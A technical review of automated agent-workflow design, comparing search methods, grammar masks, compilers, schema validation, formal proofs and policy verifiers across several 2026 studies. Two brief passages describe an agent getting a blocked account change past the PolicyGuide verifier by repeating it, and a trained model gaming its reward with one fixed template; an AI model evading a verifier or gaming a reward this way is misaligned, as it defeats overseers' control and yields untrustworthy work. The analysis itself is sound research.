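Restricting the designer to small edits can't by itself explain MoFlow's lead, because FlowSteer also builds graphs edit by edit and finished well below both free-form methods. Part of the lead may come from the evaluation, since the other six methods were not built for five objectives. Lu and colleagues adapted each one and ran it separately for eleven weightings, whereas MoFlow covered all eleven in a single search.

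MoFlow's lead also depends on the model. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other models on AIME 2026, a set of competition maths problems, using only the online version of MoFlow, and another method beat it each time. With Gemini 3 Flash, AFlow scored 30.33 and MoFlow 30.15. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ADAS scored 22.90 and MoFlow 22.13. With Claude Haiku 4.5, SkillFlow scored highest, while MoFlow and ADAS were almost level at 16.09 and 16.02. These figures come from only 20 test problems.

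In one of MoFlow's ablations, Lu and colleagues tried three other methods for choosing the next edit and kept everything else fixed, including the edit rules. The hypervolume on the problems used for the search fell by 12 to 17%. MoFlow's average lead over ADAS is smaller, at about 10% of MoFlow's own score. The ablation used only one benchmark and one model, but it suggests that the search algorithm could account for the whole lead. The reverse experiment, which would keep the search algorithm and remove the edit rules, is missing.

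The test of FlowSteer without its canvas, the program that checks its edits, comes closer to isolating the effect of the rules, but removing the canvas also removed the suggested repairs.

Wang and colleagues report the largest margin for a restricted method. Across three models and six benchmarks, FlowMAS scored 6.12 points higher than the average of five other automated methods, including ADAS and AFlow. Its lead over the best of the five must be smaller, because the average includes weak methods. On the small model Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, two of the five were 11 points behind FlowMAS on average.

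The introduction to the FlowMAS paper describes ablations of the rewards for individual steps. These rewards affect which valid edit the neural network selects, so removing them doesn't test the validity rules.

### Better designs outside the restricted space

Restricting the search space does harm if it excludes a design better than any that remain. The clearest possible example is the prompt-only search in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, which reached 30.6% on MGSM. The hand-designed debate, which needs several agents, scored 39.0%, and the best free-form design scored 53.4%. A search that changes only the prompt can't create either workflow. The prompt-only method also used a different search algorithm, so it may have missed better prompts, but the algorithm alone is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap between it and the best free-form design. However, this restriction was unrelated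 to validity, because it ruled out new workflows whether or not they would have run.

The evidence on validity rules is much weaker. With gemini-2.0-flash-lite, AFlow solved 84.0% of the hard MATH problems and Grammar Search solved 82.8%, a difference of about six problems out of 486. Singh and colleagues don't show AFlow's winning design, so it is unclear whether the grammar couldn't produce it or the sampler just didn't find it.

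The results for MoFlow have the same gap. On hard MATH problems, the most accurate workflow from the other six methods beat MoFlow's best but cost roughly ten times as much. Lu and colleagues don't identify that workflow in the text. It may have been too deep for MoFlow's limit of six operators, or MoFlow's search criteria may not have favored exploring such expensive designs further.

`MultiSelfCritic` is a better example of how much the list of components matters. Most of the grammar's components came from four hand-designed systems, but Singh and colleagues added this one only to demonstrate that the grammar is easy to extend. The best design for GPQA then used it, so a grammar limited to the original components would have excluded that design. They didn't run the search without `MultiSelfCritic`, so the loss in accuracy is unknown. It might have been small, since the best methods on GPQA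 differ by less than a point.

ARC would be a harder test for the grammar than mathematics and question answering, the only tasks Singh and colleagues tested. The best free-form design on ARC relied on expert feedback, and the grammar has no component for that. An experiment could run Grammar Search on ARC, add the feedback mechanism as a tenth component, and run it again. If the second search did better, the original grammar had excluded a useful design. Singh and colleagues suggest that a language model could extend the grammar in this way. The model would then write free-form code only for single components, which a program can test before they enter the library.

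## Workflow benchmarks that separate valid structure from correct results

A program that searches through many designs loses only one attempt to a bad one, but someone who asks a language model for a particular workflow usually gets a single design and has to decide whether to trust it. Several studies from 2026 test the single-design case and score the design's structure separately from its correctness. Their results roughly indicate how many errors would remain if every design were well-formed.

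### Pass rate and resolve rate

*Chat2Workflow* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 27 tasks with 79 instructions in total, based on workflows that people had built for Dify and Coze, two platforms where users assemble agent workflows from connected nodes. Each task is a short conversation in which each new instruction adds to the workflow, changes it or removes part of it. The model can use 20 types of node. It writes a simplified JSON file, which a program converts into the platform's own format.

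The pass rate is the share of instructions for which the model's answer gets through four checks in a row:

1. The answer contains a list of chosen nodes, a plan and a JSON file that parses.
2. The JSON file converts to Dify's format and Dify can import it.
3. The workflow has exactly the input and output variables that the instruction names.
4. GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, finds that the node list, plan and workflow agree, and that the list includes the node types the task needs.

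None of these checks runs the workflow, but the resolve rate requires running it on three test cases per instruction. The rate is the share of all test cases that the workflows solve. A workflow solves a case if its run produces an output, any files have the right type, and GPT-5.1 judges that any text meets the instruction. Three human reviewers unanimously accepted GPT-5.1's work in 97% of sampled cases for the pass rate and 93% for the resolve rate.

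Zhong and colleagues tested 15 models and averaged three runs. These are the results for the five models with the highest resolve rates and two weaker ones. The last column divides the resolve rate by the pass rate:

| Model | Pass rate (%) | Resolve rate (%) | Resolved, as a share of passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 80.2 | 60.2 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.3 | 48.0 | 67 |
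| GPT-5.2 | 67.5 | 47.4 | 70 |
| GLM-4.7 | 69.2 | 46.6 | 67 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 57.8 | 36.0 | 62 |
| GLM-4.6 | 62.5 | 35.0 | 56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9 | 6.6 | 47 |

The two-stage design implies that only workflows that pass the first stage go on to the test cases. If so, the last column is the success rate of workflows with an acceptable structure, and even the best model's workflows failed a quarter of their test cases. Newer models would probably score higher on both rates, but all 15 models showed a gap between the two.

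### Workflows that pass and then fail

One task asks for a study planner. The user describes what they want to learn, and the workflow extracts the subject, the goals, the learning preferences and the time available, then writes a study plan. A model could answer with this:

```
Start (instruction) ──> Parameter Extractor ──> LLM ──> End (plan)
```

Suppose the prompt in the `LLM` node uses the subject and the goals but leaves out the time available. The file parses and imports, the variables have the right names, and the node list matches the workflow, so this design could pass all four checks, and it would run without an error. But somebody with two hours a week might get a plan that needs twenty, and the test case would fail.

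This example is invented, but the published rates show that real workflows also pass and then fail their test cases. On developer tasks, Qwen3-Coder-480B had a pass rate of 25% and a resolve rate of zero. There were eight developer instructions and three runs, so six of the 24 workflows passed, but they failed all 18 of their test cases. On education tasks, nine of Qwen3-14B's workflows passed, but none solved any test cases.

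A higher pass rate doesn't always come with a higher resolve rate. On developer tasks, GLM-4.6 had a slightly higher pass rate than its successor, GLM-4.7 (45.8% against 41.7%), but it resolved 5.6% of the test cases, while GLM-4.7 resolved 19.5%.

The pass rate is also stricter than structural validity in one respect. In the second round of the study planner task, GLM-4.6 used two node types that it hadn't listed, which breaks the fourth check even though the workflow might run. In the same round, Kimi-K2-Instruct made a structural mistake that kept its workflow from running. It drew an edge from a loop node to the start node inside that loop, where Dify allows only containment. A mask could rule out this edge, because the rule depends only on which node contains which.

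Masking could prevent other common faults just as easily, including unclosed brackets, references to later nodes, and connections to nodes that don't exist. Zhong and colleagues tried repairing faults instead. Their agent gets up to five attempts, checks each one, and has repair modules for four frequent errors: stray code fences, broken JSON, wrong node order and mismatched node lists. The agent raised the resolve rate by 4.8 points for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 points for GPT-5.2. The repairs account for only part of that gain, because the agent also had better instructions and a summary of earlier variables.

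### A short notation and a compiler

Chat2Workflow's converter reduces how much the model has to write. The converter in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues, 2026) does much more. The team works at Microsoft on software that routes calls and chats in customer service centres. Administrators describe a rule in plain language, and the system has to turn it into a graph of conditions and actions in the platform's JSON format. One such rule, slightly shortened, is to raise the priority of waiting customers in the US region by 10 every 10 seconds for three minutes, then end the conversation.

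In the basic version, a model gets one very long prompt and writes the JSON directly. In the alternative, it writes a compact description in YAML, a format with little punctuation, and an ordinary program compiles that into JSON. The compiler also expands shorthand. For example, a rule for all customers except those in the US and Canada needs the condition "region is not US *and* region is not Canada". A model may easily write "or" instead of "and", which makes the condition true for every customer, since nobody is in both regions. In the short notation, the model just lists the excluded regions, and the compiler writes the condition.

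A third component, the selector, is a separate model call that picks the actions, conditions and examples relevant to the rule, so that the main prompt can be shorter. Iyer and colleagues tested four models on 635 synthetic rules. The table gives the percentage of workflows that Claude Opus 4.6 judged correct:

| Model | Direct JSON | Selector, direct JSON | Notation and compiler | Selector, notation and compiler |
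|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 65.2 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 56.4 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 80.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.1 | 80.5 | 88.8 | 88.8 |

With the compiler, 99 to 100% of the outputs were valid JSON. Validity can't explain the large gain for GPT-5.3-chat, because malformed JSON was already rare, at 1.2 errors per 100 rules across all models. Iyer and colleagues attribute the gain to the model having less structure to write. When GPT-5.3-chat wrote JSON directly, it got about 93% of the conditions exactly right for rules with one or two condition-action pairs, but almost none right for rules with more than 15. With the selector and compiler, it stayed above 55% for rules with 13 to 15 pairs.

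The selector alone helped GPT-5.3-chat nearly as much as the notation alone. This weakens the case for the notation somewhat, although the comparison is imperfect because the selectors in the two versions that had one were tuned differently. For GPT-4.1, the notation alone did not raise the judge's score, but the share of rules whose conditions exactly matched the correct ones rose from 70.1% to 78.3%.

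### Errors that the compiler leaves

At one point, the paper describes the remaining errors as missing content and wrong values. Its results include evidence of both. GPT-5.3-chat with the full system chose the right set of actions for 92.6% of rules, but got both the actions and their parameters right for only 82.8%. However, the most common error in the paper's own count was putting actions in the wrong order, which was involved in about half of all failures across every version of the system.

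The alternatives to direct JSON roughly halved errors from missing parts, from 12.6 to 5.7 per 100 rules, and errors in exclusions, from 8.3 to 3.7. Confusions of "and" with "or" between different conditions stayed at six to seven per 100 rules. Only the full system reduced ordering errors, from 12.5 to 9.1. These counts are approximate because they come from a keyword search through the judge's explanations.

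The rule about waiting customers shows why a compiler can't prevent such errors. The correct graph has an edge from the three-minute timer to the action that ends the conversation. If the model reverses that edge, the conversation ends before the timer starts. Both graphs are acyclic and use the same components, so the compiler translates either one into valid JSON.

### Compiling compared with masking

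A token mask would not catch the reversed edge either, unless its rules covered timers. But unlike a mask, a compiler works with any model that returns text. It causes no distribution distortion, because it leaves the model's probabilities alone, and it shortens what the model writes. With a mask on the full JSON format, the model would still have to write every branch of a long rule, and the mask would accept a file with one branch missing.

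A compiler cannot process a description that breaks the rules of its notation. In the tests, this happened only with the selector, when 2.0% of GPT-4.1's descriptions and 0.2% of Claude's failed to compile. The system repaired all but one of them, leaving one failure in 5,080 attempts. A mask enforcing the notation's rules during decoding would have prevented the malformed descriptions. Iyer and colleagues mention grammar-constrained decoding as related work but did not test it with their system.

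### Learned and enforced structure

A model can also learn to write valid structures, which might make a mask unnecessary. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, compared training with masking on BPMN, a standard notation for business process diagrams. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions into process models. During training, a program scored each output on how well it followed BPMN's structural rules, how easy it was to read and how closely it matched a reference process model.

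Rombach and colleagues tested six versions of this reward from two starting points, a general model and one already fine-tuned on process models. They ran each combination with and without a grammar constraining the model while it generated its output. That gives 24 configurations per model and 48 in all, each tested on 105 descriptions.

Without the grammar, reinforcement learning with a reward that weighted the three scores equally raised the fine-tuned Llama model's valid outputs from 36 to 102 out of 105, and Qwen's from 78 to 101. Adding the grammar to these well-trained models had no clear effect because they already wrote well-formed output. The grammar modestly improved validity for configurations with a poorer reward or no fine-tuning, but it didn't fix their other weaknesses. Rombach and colleagues describe these effects without giving figures for the runs that used the grammar.

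All 48 configurations include reinforcement learning, so they don't show how far a grammar alone would have raised the number of valid outputs above 36. That result would be more useful to a team that can't afford to train a model.

The grammar guarantees little more than a well-formed JSON document with the expected top-level fields. Rombach and colleagues give an example of a rule it doesn't enforce. In BPMN, a pool contains the steps of one participant, such as a customer or a supplier. A sequence flow sets the order of steps and must stay inside one pool, while a message flow connects different pools. The grammar lets the model write a sequence flow from "send order" in the customer's pool to "check stock" in the supplier's, because each name is acceptable by itself.

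A constraint that tracks declared names could enforce this rule. If the file lists each pool's steps before the flows, the slots of Zhang and colleagues could limit a flow's second step to those in the same pool as its first. The process might still not match the description.

Training on a score has a similar limit. When invalid outputs received a reward of zero instead of a penalty, Qwen produced 104 valid outputs out of 105, the most of any configuration without a grammar. But its scores for following BPMN's rules hardly varied between descriptions, and Rombach and colleagues conclude that it was using one simple template for everything. Its outputs matched the reference models less closely than those of any other Qwen configuration without a grammar.

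### Schema-valid outputs that fail the task

Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, measured how often valid outputs are wrong. They tested single steps of business workflows, not workflow designs. They ran gpt-4o-mini through five agent libraries and the provider's own software kit. Its tasks were to extract data from invoices and complaints, write database queries, summarise reports, answer questions about company policy and decide how to handle support requests. Each output had to fit a schema, a formal description of the required fields and their types. A program then scored the output against the known answer and flagged it if the score was below 0.99.

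| Task | Schema-valid outputs | Flagged | Share flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy questions | 609 | 370 | 61 |
| Data extraction | 1,194 | 642 | 54 |
| Support requests | 551 | 175 | 32 |
| Database queries | 600 | 94 | 16 |
| Report summaries | 737 | 9 | 1 |

Overall, the program flagged 35% of the valid outputs. An otherwise correct record with one wrong field counts as a failure. No person has checked the flags, and Shapiro and colleagues call them possible errors. The support requests come closest to agent design, because the model must choose a tool and decide whether a person should review the case.

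The study's comparison of libraries is less reliable. Three of the libraries produced valid output almost every time, while the provider's kit did so in only 38.8% of cases but reached 100% in a small follow-up test. Every case in the main run was run three times, and the kit's rate on three of the five tasks was 33.3%, which would fit a technical fault that spoiled two of the three rounds. Its average extraction score of 0.307 also fits this explanation, because if invalid outputs scored zero, the valid third averaged about 0.92, the same as the best libraries. This problem affects the flag rates in the table less because they cover only valid outputs.

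### How a constraint can hide an error

Shapiro and colleagues cite *The Constraint Tax* (2026) for the claim that a strict schema can produce more answers that are valid but wrong. That paper studies models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. According to *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026), enforcing the schema made their output fully valid but lowered the share of correct answers. *The Constraint Tax* suggests this happens because a small model may need to write down intermediate steps, which a rigid schema allows only inside fields meant for other software.

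The proof by Nguyen and colleagues assumes that the reasoning stays the same, so it does not rule out such a loss here, where the schema leaves no room for reasoning. Chat2Workflow avoids the problem by having the model write its plan before the JSON file.

Other studies looked at tool calls, where a model names a function and supplies its arguments. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), five small models produced between 78.6% and 92.9% valid output without a constraint and 100% with one. The constraint repaired misplaced fields and numbers written as text, but could not supply a call the model had left out. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) describes calls where the model picked the wrong value from a fixed list of permitted ones.

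*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) provides data for roughly estimating how many visible errors become hidden. It tested models from four families on a benchmark that compares each tool call with the expected function and arguments. The schema changed nothing for Llama and Mistral, whose calls were already well-formed. For Qwen3-8B, the share of well-formed calls rose by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls rose by only 5.5. If the schema left the other calls unchanged, about two thirds of the repaired calls were wrong.

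Suppose the same happens with agent designs. Out of 100 unmasked designs, 68 are correct, 17 are valid but wrong, and 15 are malformed. A mask turns the 15 into five correct designs and ten wrong ones. The last row shows what would happen if the system discarded malformed designs and tried again until it had 100 valid ones:

| Method | Correct | Valid but wrong | Malformed | Wrong, as a share of valid designs |
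|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 68 | 17 | 15 | 20% |
| Mask | 73 | 27 | 0 | 27% |
| Retry until valid | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% |

The mask yields more correct designs than a single unmasked attempt, but each valid design is less likely to be correct. This happens whenever the repaired designs are wrong more often than those that would have been valid without the mask. The figures for retrying are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that malformed designs are no more common on difficult requests than on easy ones.

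The shift matters because a malformed design usually does less harm than a valid but incorrect one. The platform refuses to import a malformed design, so nothing runs, and an error message usually points to the fault. The workflow with the reversed timer edge would import successfully and end every US customer's conversation as soon as they started waiting. The condition with "or" in place of "and" would apply a rule to all customers, including those it was meant to leave out. Neither mistake produces an error message, so the person at Microsoft who reviews each generated workflow before it goes live would have to notice one reversed edge in a graph that may have 15 branches.

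A system that masks forbidden tokens can still get a warning like the one a syntax error gives, by recording how much probability the model put on those tokens at each step. It could then send the designs where this probability was highest to a reviewer, or run them on test cases first. None of these studies tried this, and it would not flag a valid but wrong design that the model wrote confidently.

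## Proofs about composed agents and the assumptions they rest on

Some properties hold for every valid design, even one that gives wrong answers. For example, all its components come from the library, and all its edges lead to nodes that exist. What else we can conclude from the design alone depends on what we assume about the models inside it, so formal proofs about agent systems have to state those assumptions.

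### Model calls as black boxes

A lambda calculus is a minimal programming language in which every program consists of functions. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, extends a typed lambda calculus with constructs for agents. These are the main ones, in slightly simplified notation:

| Construct | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `lam p θ` | call the model `θ` with the prompt `p` |
| `tool[f]` | call the external function `f` |
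| `a » b` | run `a` and pass its result to `b` |
| `case` | choose a branch according to a label |
| `guard a P` | run `a` and stop with an error if the result fails the test `P` |
| `fix n a` | repeat `a` for at most `n` rounds |

Liu treats a model call as an oracle, so the calculus describes only its input and output. Both are strings, so every model call has type `Str → Str`, whatever its prompt. A sequence `a » b` is well-typed if `b` accepts the type that `a` returns.

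The five-reasoner design also has the type `Str → Str`, because the voter turns the five strings back into one. As in the grammar of Singh and colleagues, `SelfCritic` can't come directly after the five reasoners.

By Liu's type-safety theorem, every well-typed design, when run, either produces a value of its declared type or stops at a failed guard. The proof follows the standard pattern of showing progress and preservation. Progress means that an unfinished computation can always take another step unless a guard has failed, and preservation means that no step changes the type.

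This guarantee is weak for model calls because they all have the same type. A translator and a component that writes database queries can run in either order. The theorem still holds if a reasoner answers a maths question with a poem, since a poem is a string.

For routing, the proof also assumes that each `case` receives a label from a fixed list. A model returns arbitrary text, so some code has to convert the text into a label. Liu gives the example of a router with no default branch, which fails at run time if the model's classification is not on the list. A token mask that allows only the listed labels would prevent this failure, though the model could still pick the wrong label.

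### Loops with a fixed number of rounds

Many agents run in a loop known as ReAct, in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and starts again. Liu models this loop with two rules, where $v$ is the current input and $e$ is the body of the loop:

$$\text{fix}_0\; e\; v \to v \qquad\qquad \text{fix}_n\; e\; v \to e\,(\lambda x.\, \text{fix}_{n-1}\; e\; x)\; v \quad (n > 0)$$

The body receives the current input and a copy of the loop with one fewer round left. It can start another round by calling this copy, or finish by returning a result. In a typical ReAct agent, the model finishes by choosing a tool called `terminate`, which returns its input unchanged. If the model never chooses it, the loop ends when the counter reaches zero.

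The termination theorem shows that the loop ends within $n$ rounds if every model call and tool call returns. Liu verified the proofs with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the Coq version assumes as an axiom that these calls return, which is false when a service hangs.

The proof also assumes that the body calls the copy at most once per round. Liu's typing rules don't enforce this. Suppose the body splits a document in two, passes each half to the copy and merges the results. It is well-typed, but the number of rounds is now

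$$U(n) = 1 + 2\,U(n-1), \quad U(0) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad U(n) = 2^n - 1$$

With a limit of 20, the loop can run for 1,048,575 rounds. It still ends, but much too late to be useful. A constrainer for designs with recursion would therefore have to check the types and also count the self-calls on each path through the body.

Liu uses the same theorem to derive a cost limit of $n$ times the price of the most expensive call. Liu counts one call per round in the proof, although a ReAct round contains both a model call and a tool call. When testing the limit, Liu counts two, which gives 40 calls for a 20-round agent. The loop also adds each tool result to the model's next input, so later calls tend to cost more than earlier ones, and a budget based on the price of the first call would be too low.

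In the overview, Liu says the loop gets stuck at zero rounds, but the formal rule returns the input. Under that rule, a research agent that runs out of rounds returns its notes instead of an answer. Both theorems still hold, because the notes are a string and the loop has ended. But the next component receives no indication that the work is unfinished.

All these results concern terms of the calculus, but engineers write configuration files, which Liu's compiler translates into such terms. The file formats have no formal semantics, so Liu tested the translation on 125 cases instead of proving it correct. Liu also ran a calculus-based checker on real configuration files, and it has the same limitation.

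### One structure, many error rates

Suppose the five reasoners answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 30% of the time. The voter counts correctly, so the vote is wrong when at least three reasoners are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability is

$$\binom{5}{3} 0.3^3 \cdot 0.7^2 + \binom{5}{4} 0.3^4 \cdot 0.7 + 0.3^5 \approx 0.163$$

The vote then cuts the error rate from 30% to about 16%. If all five always make the same mistakes, it stays at 30%. Other patterns give other results, even though each reasoner is still wrong 30% of the time:

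| Pattern of errors | Vote wrong |
|---|---|
| One reasoner is wrong on half the questions, two on the other half | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 16% |
| All five share one answer on half the questions and err independently on the rest | 23% |
| All five are always right or wrong together | 30% |
| Three reasoners are wrong on half the questions, none on the other half | 50% |

The first and last rows assume that the reasoners take turns being wrong. These rows are the extremes because the five reasoners produce an average of 1.5 wrong answers per question, and the vote fails only when at least three reasoners are wrong on the same question. Every row has the same design, so no grammar or type system that checks only the design can tell the rows apart.

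Liu's proofs keep the calculus simple by assuming that models run at temperature 0, where each prompt has exactly one answer. Five `StepByStep` reasoners that share a model and a prompt would then always agree, so voting would have no benefit in this design. The vote would be wrong 30% of the time, and four of the five calls would be wasted.

At higher temperatures the answers vary, but a misleading question can still fool all five reasoners. A grammar could require five different models or roles, which might make shared errors less common, but measuring the effect requires test runs.

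### Contracts between steps in Lean4Agent

*Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each step a contract, because types as broad as `Str` don't describe what the step is supposed to achieve. The contract has preconditions, which must hold before the step runs, and postconditions, which should hold afterwards. The paper expresses these contracts in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check proofs.

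The method relies on an assumption called LLMExec. Let $\Pi$ be the situation before a step $v$, $\Pi'$ the situation after it, and $\rho^{\text{pre}}$ and $\rho^{\text{post}}$ the step's conditions. The assumption is that for every step and every situation,

$$\Pi \models \rho^{\text{pre}} \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \Pi' = \text{LLM}(v, \Pi) \;\text{ such that }\; \Pi' \models \rho^{\text{post}}$$

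If a step's preconditions hold, the model can produce a result that satisfies its postconditions. The remaining task is to show that every step's preconditions follow from the workflow's inputs and the postconditions of earlier steps. Lean can do this before anybody runs the workflow.

In one workflow for fixing software bugs, each step runs without access to the earlier conversation. The step `verify_fix` needs details of how an earlier step made the fix, but no variable passes on all of them. Lean4Agent reports the missing information as an unmet precondition. The workflow had passed the ordinary checker for its file format, which does not test whether a step has the information it needs.

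LLMExec requires only that a good result is possible, but a real run may not produce one. If each of ten steps independently meets its postconditions 95% of the time, all ten do so in only about 60% of runs. In one run of a verified workflow, GPT-5.2 fixed a symptom of a bug in the Django web framework but missed the cause. The `verify_fix` step then approved the repair while tests were still failing. A separate layer of Lean4Agent, which compares recorded runs with the contracts, traced the failure to this step.

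A language model writes the contracts from each step's instructions. When Wang and colleagues checked 1,460 of its annotations by hand, they found 36 errors, and correcting them changed no verdict. The conditions in 158 of the annotations are stated only in ordinary language, so only a language model can judge whether a run satisfied them.

To test whether verification predicts success, the Lean4Agent team had Claude Opus 4.6 write candidate workflows for two benchmarks. For each benchmark, they picked three workflows that passed verification and three that failed, and ran them with five models. On 50 hard software bugs from SWE-Bench Verified, the passing workflows solved 58.3% and the failing ones 43.5%. On 100 questions about AI papers, the scores were 36.6% and 27.5%.

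Each group had only three workflows, so part of the gap may come from other differences. For example, the passing bug-fixing workflows also tended to have better retry loops. Some of the rules also encode advice about the task, such as judging all the options of a multiple-choice question consistently. Of 40 candidate workflows for the paper questions, 21 failed verification, 13 of them only because of such rules about the whole graph.

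The repair experiments are more direct because they change only the fault that Lean4Agent reported. Giving the steps in a failing bug-fixing workflow access to the conversation raised GPT-5.2's score from 52% to 62% and GLM-5's from 48% to 60%. Passing on the reasons behind each judgment in a workflow for the paper questions raised GLM-5's score from 22% to 43%. Missing information therefore causes some failures. Many others have different causes, since even the verified workflows failed on more than 40% of the bugs and more than 60% of the questions.

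### Twelve rules for joining building blocks

Lean4Agent needs a contract for each step. In *Composing Verifiable Conceptual Models via Building Blocks*, Flandre, Nwala and Giabbanelli (2026) instead assign each component to a general category, such as observing, assessing, planning or enforcing. They also give every message a type, so observations and decisions have different types. Twelve fixed rules determine which combinations of components are acceptable.

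The examples include moderation on a social network. One rule requires a workflow to combine the evidence from a post and from user reports before it changes the author's trust score. Otherwise the same post could lower the score twice. Another requires a ban to pass through a decision stage, so that a single observation can't trigger it. A third requires a route for appeals. If a ban stops someone from writing on any page, and an appeal requires writing on a page, that person can't appeal even though the route exists.

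Flandre and colleagues tested their program on 48 workflows based on three case studies. Half were correct, and the other half had one to three planted errors each. The program found every error and raised no false alarms. It also gave the expected result on 168 variants that kept the logic but changed the graph, for instance by splitting one agent's work between two.

The planted errors were violations of the same twelve rules that the program checks. Flandre and colleagues point out that the test therefore measures whether the program implements its rules correctly. The perfect score does not show how many real design faults the rules would catch, and that number is unknown.

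The program can confirm that a block labelled as a policy gate comes before every ban, but it doesn't read prompts or inspect tool calls, so a gate whose prompt is "approve every request" also passes. The rules suit constrained decoding well within that limit. They depend only on the graph, its labels and its message types, so a constrainer could enforce them while a model is still building the design.

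### Whether agents follow an imposed workflow

All three methods assume that the running system follows its graph. Customer service is a good place to test this assumption because company policies prescribe both what an agent may do and in what order. A telecom policy, for example, may require the agent to diagnose a fault, tell the customer how to fix it and then confirm that the fix worked.

In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) had GPT 5.4 convert such policies into workflow graphs. Before PolicyGuide's agent replies to the customer, a second model, the verifier, identifies how far the conversation has got through the graph and gives the agent the next step. If the agent tries to change an account too early, the software blocks the first attempt.

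The tests of PolicyGuide used GPT 5.4 as the agent in simulated conversations from a benchmark called τ²-bench. A task counted as solved only if the agent succeeded in all four attempts. PolicyGuide raised the share of solved tasks from 46.0% to 62.0% for an airline and from 19.3% to 61.4% for a telecom company. For a retailer, the rise from 59.6% to 61.4% was not statistically significant. The retailer's policy has almost no rules about the order of steps, whereas about half of the telecom rules concern order.

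A further experiment separated the graph from the verifier. It used all 50 airline tasks and 40 tasks each for the other two companies, so some scores differ from those above:

| Set-up | Airline (%) | Retail (%) | Telecom (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with the policy text | 46.0 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Agent with the graph in its prompt | 48.0 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Agent and a verifier that uses the policy text | 52.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
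| Agent and a verifier that uses the graph | 62.0 | 72.5 | 67.5 |

Putting a good workflow in the prompt made little difference to the airline and telecom results and made the retail results much worse. On tasks where the agent had to make a permitted change to an account, the workflow didn't help in any of the three domains. A newer model might follow such a workflow more reliably, but the design can't ensure this.

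Kang and colleagues also prove when a verifier can guarantee that an agent follows its workflow. They call a sequence of actions valid if it is completable, in the same sense as a partial design. An ideal verifier keeps the sequence valid if and only if it checks every action that could be the first to break the rules, before that action takes effect. For example, a verifier that checks only account changes doesn't detect that the agent skipped a diagnosis earlier.

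PolicyGuide doesn't meet these conditions. Its verifier is a language model and can misjudge a step. The verifier normally runs only after the customer has said something, and an agent can get a blocked change through by immediately repeating it. In an audit of 160 telecom runs, the agent reached the right result and followed the required order in 56.2% of runs with PolicyGuide, compared with 17.5% without it. More than a third of the guided runs with the right result still broke at least one of the audit's rules.

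### Moving the control flow into a program

The alternative is to control the order of steps with code instead of the model. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a compiler called ARTIC that turns written instructions into a program. Each step declares which intermediate results, or artifacts, it reads and writes. A model still carries out the individual steps, but ordinary Python code passes artifacts between them and selects the next step.

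One of their examples is a medical workflow that assigns patients to a care programme. A patient qualifies for complex care with a high risk score *or* a recent acute illness. A model given the full instructions may treat the "or" as "and" and reject a patient who meets only one condition. In the compiled version, code routes the patient according to the two facts, and the step that judges the illness isn't given the referring doctor's request for a different programme.

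Xu and colleagues tested ARTIC on 488 cases from 11 domains, including healthcare, customer service and the handling of dangerous goods. These are the average percentages of cases that three models resolved:

| Model that ran the steps | Written instructions | Python from a coding agent | ARTIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 62 | 73 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 46 | 73 | 82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60 | 72 | 85 |

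ARTIC also made the results more repeatable. In a test of only 25 cases from the medical workflow, about 72% were correct in all ten runs with ARTIC, compared with 16% with the written instructions.

The compiler can still mistranslate the instructions. In one draft, the program checked that a referral existed but not that it came from someone entitled to make one. ARTIC found the error by having a model simulate both versions on an invented case and comparing the outcomes. Such checks do not catch every error. On warehouse inspections, Qwen3-235B resolved 80% of cases from the written instructions but only 50% with the compiled workflow.

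All three models scored exactly 50% in this domain with the compiled workflow, which suggests the workflow contained a mistake that every model repeated. Xu and colleagues attribute the low scores to decisions that need judgment, but that doesn't explain why Qwen3-235B did so much better without the compiler.

The design guarantees the order of steps when a program executes the graph, because the program won't start a step before its turn. If a model reads the graph in its prompt instead, the order is an instruction that the model may not follow.

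### What a valid design implies

The proofs and experiments give the following division. The first four properties follow from a suitable set of design rules, as long as the conditions in the last column hold:

| Property of the running system | Does it follow from the design? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| It contains only listed components | yes | no component can create others |
| Outputs fit the inputs they feed | yes | code checks or converts what models write |
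| Loops end within a known number of rounds | yes | at most one self-call per round, and every call returns |
| Steps run in the designed order | yes | a program executes the graph |
| Tool arguments make sense | no | types and ranges don't capture what the situation requires |
| Models obey their prompts | no | a prompt changes probabilities but forbids nothing |
| The answer is correct | no | it depends on the models' errors and how they coincide |

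A schema can restrict tool arguments quite tightly, but in the three policies Kang and colleagues analyzed, a program could check only 15 of 121 separate requirements from the arguments of a tool call alone. One of the 15 is a telecom rule that limits a data top-up to 2 GB. A schema can enforce that limit, but it can't establish that the customer agreed to the price or that the top-up is for the right phone line.

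### Slots that let other components in

Even the list of components, the first row of the table, can fail to show what a design does, although it gives the right number of model calls. Suppose someone removes `Debate` from the library because debates cost too much. A model could still write `RoleBased[1]` with the role "imagine five experts who argue for two rounds, then report their consensus". This design is valid and contains a single reasoner, but that reasoner simulates a debate within one answer.

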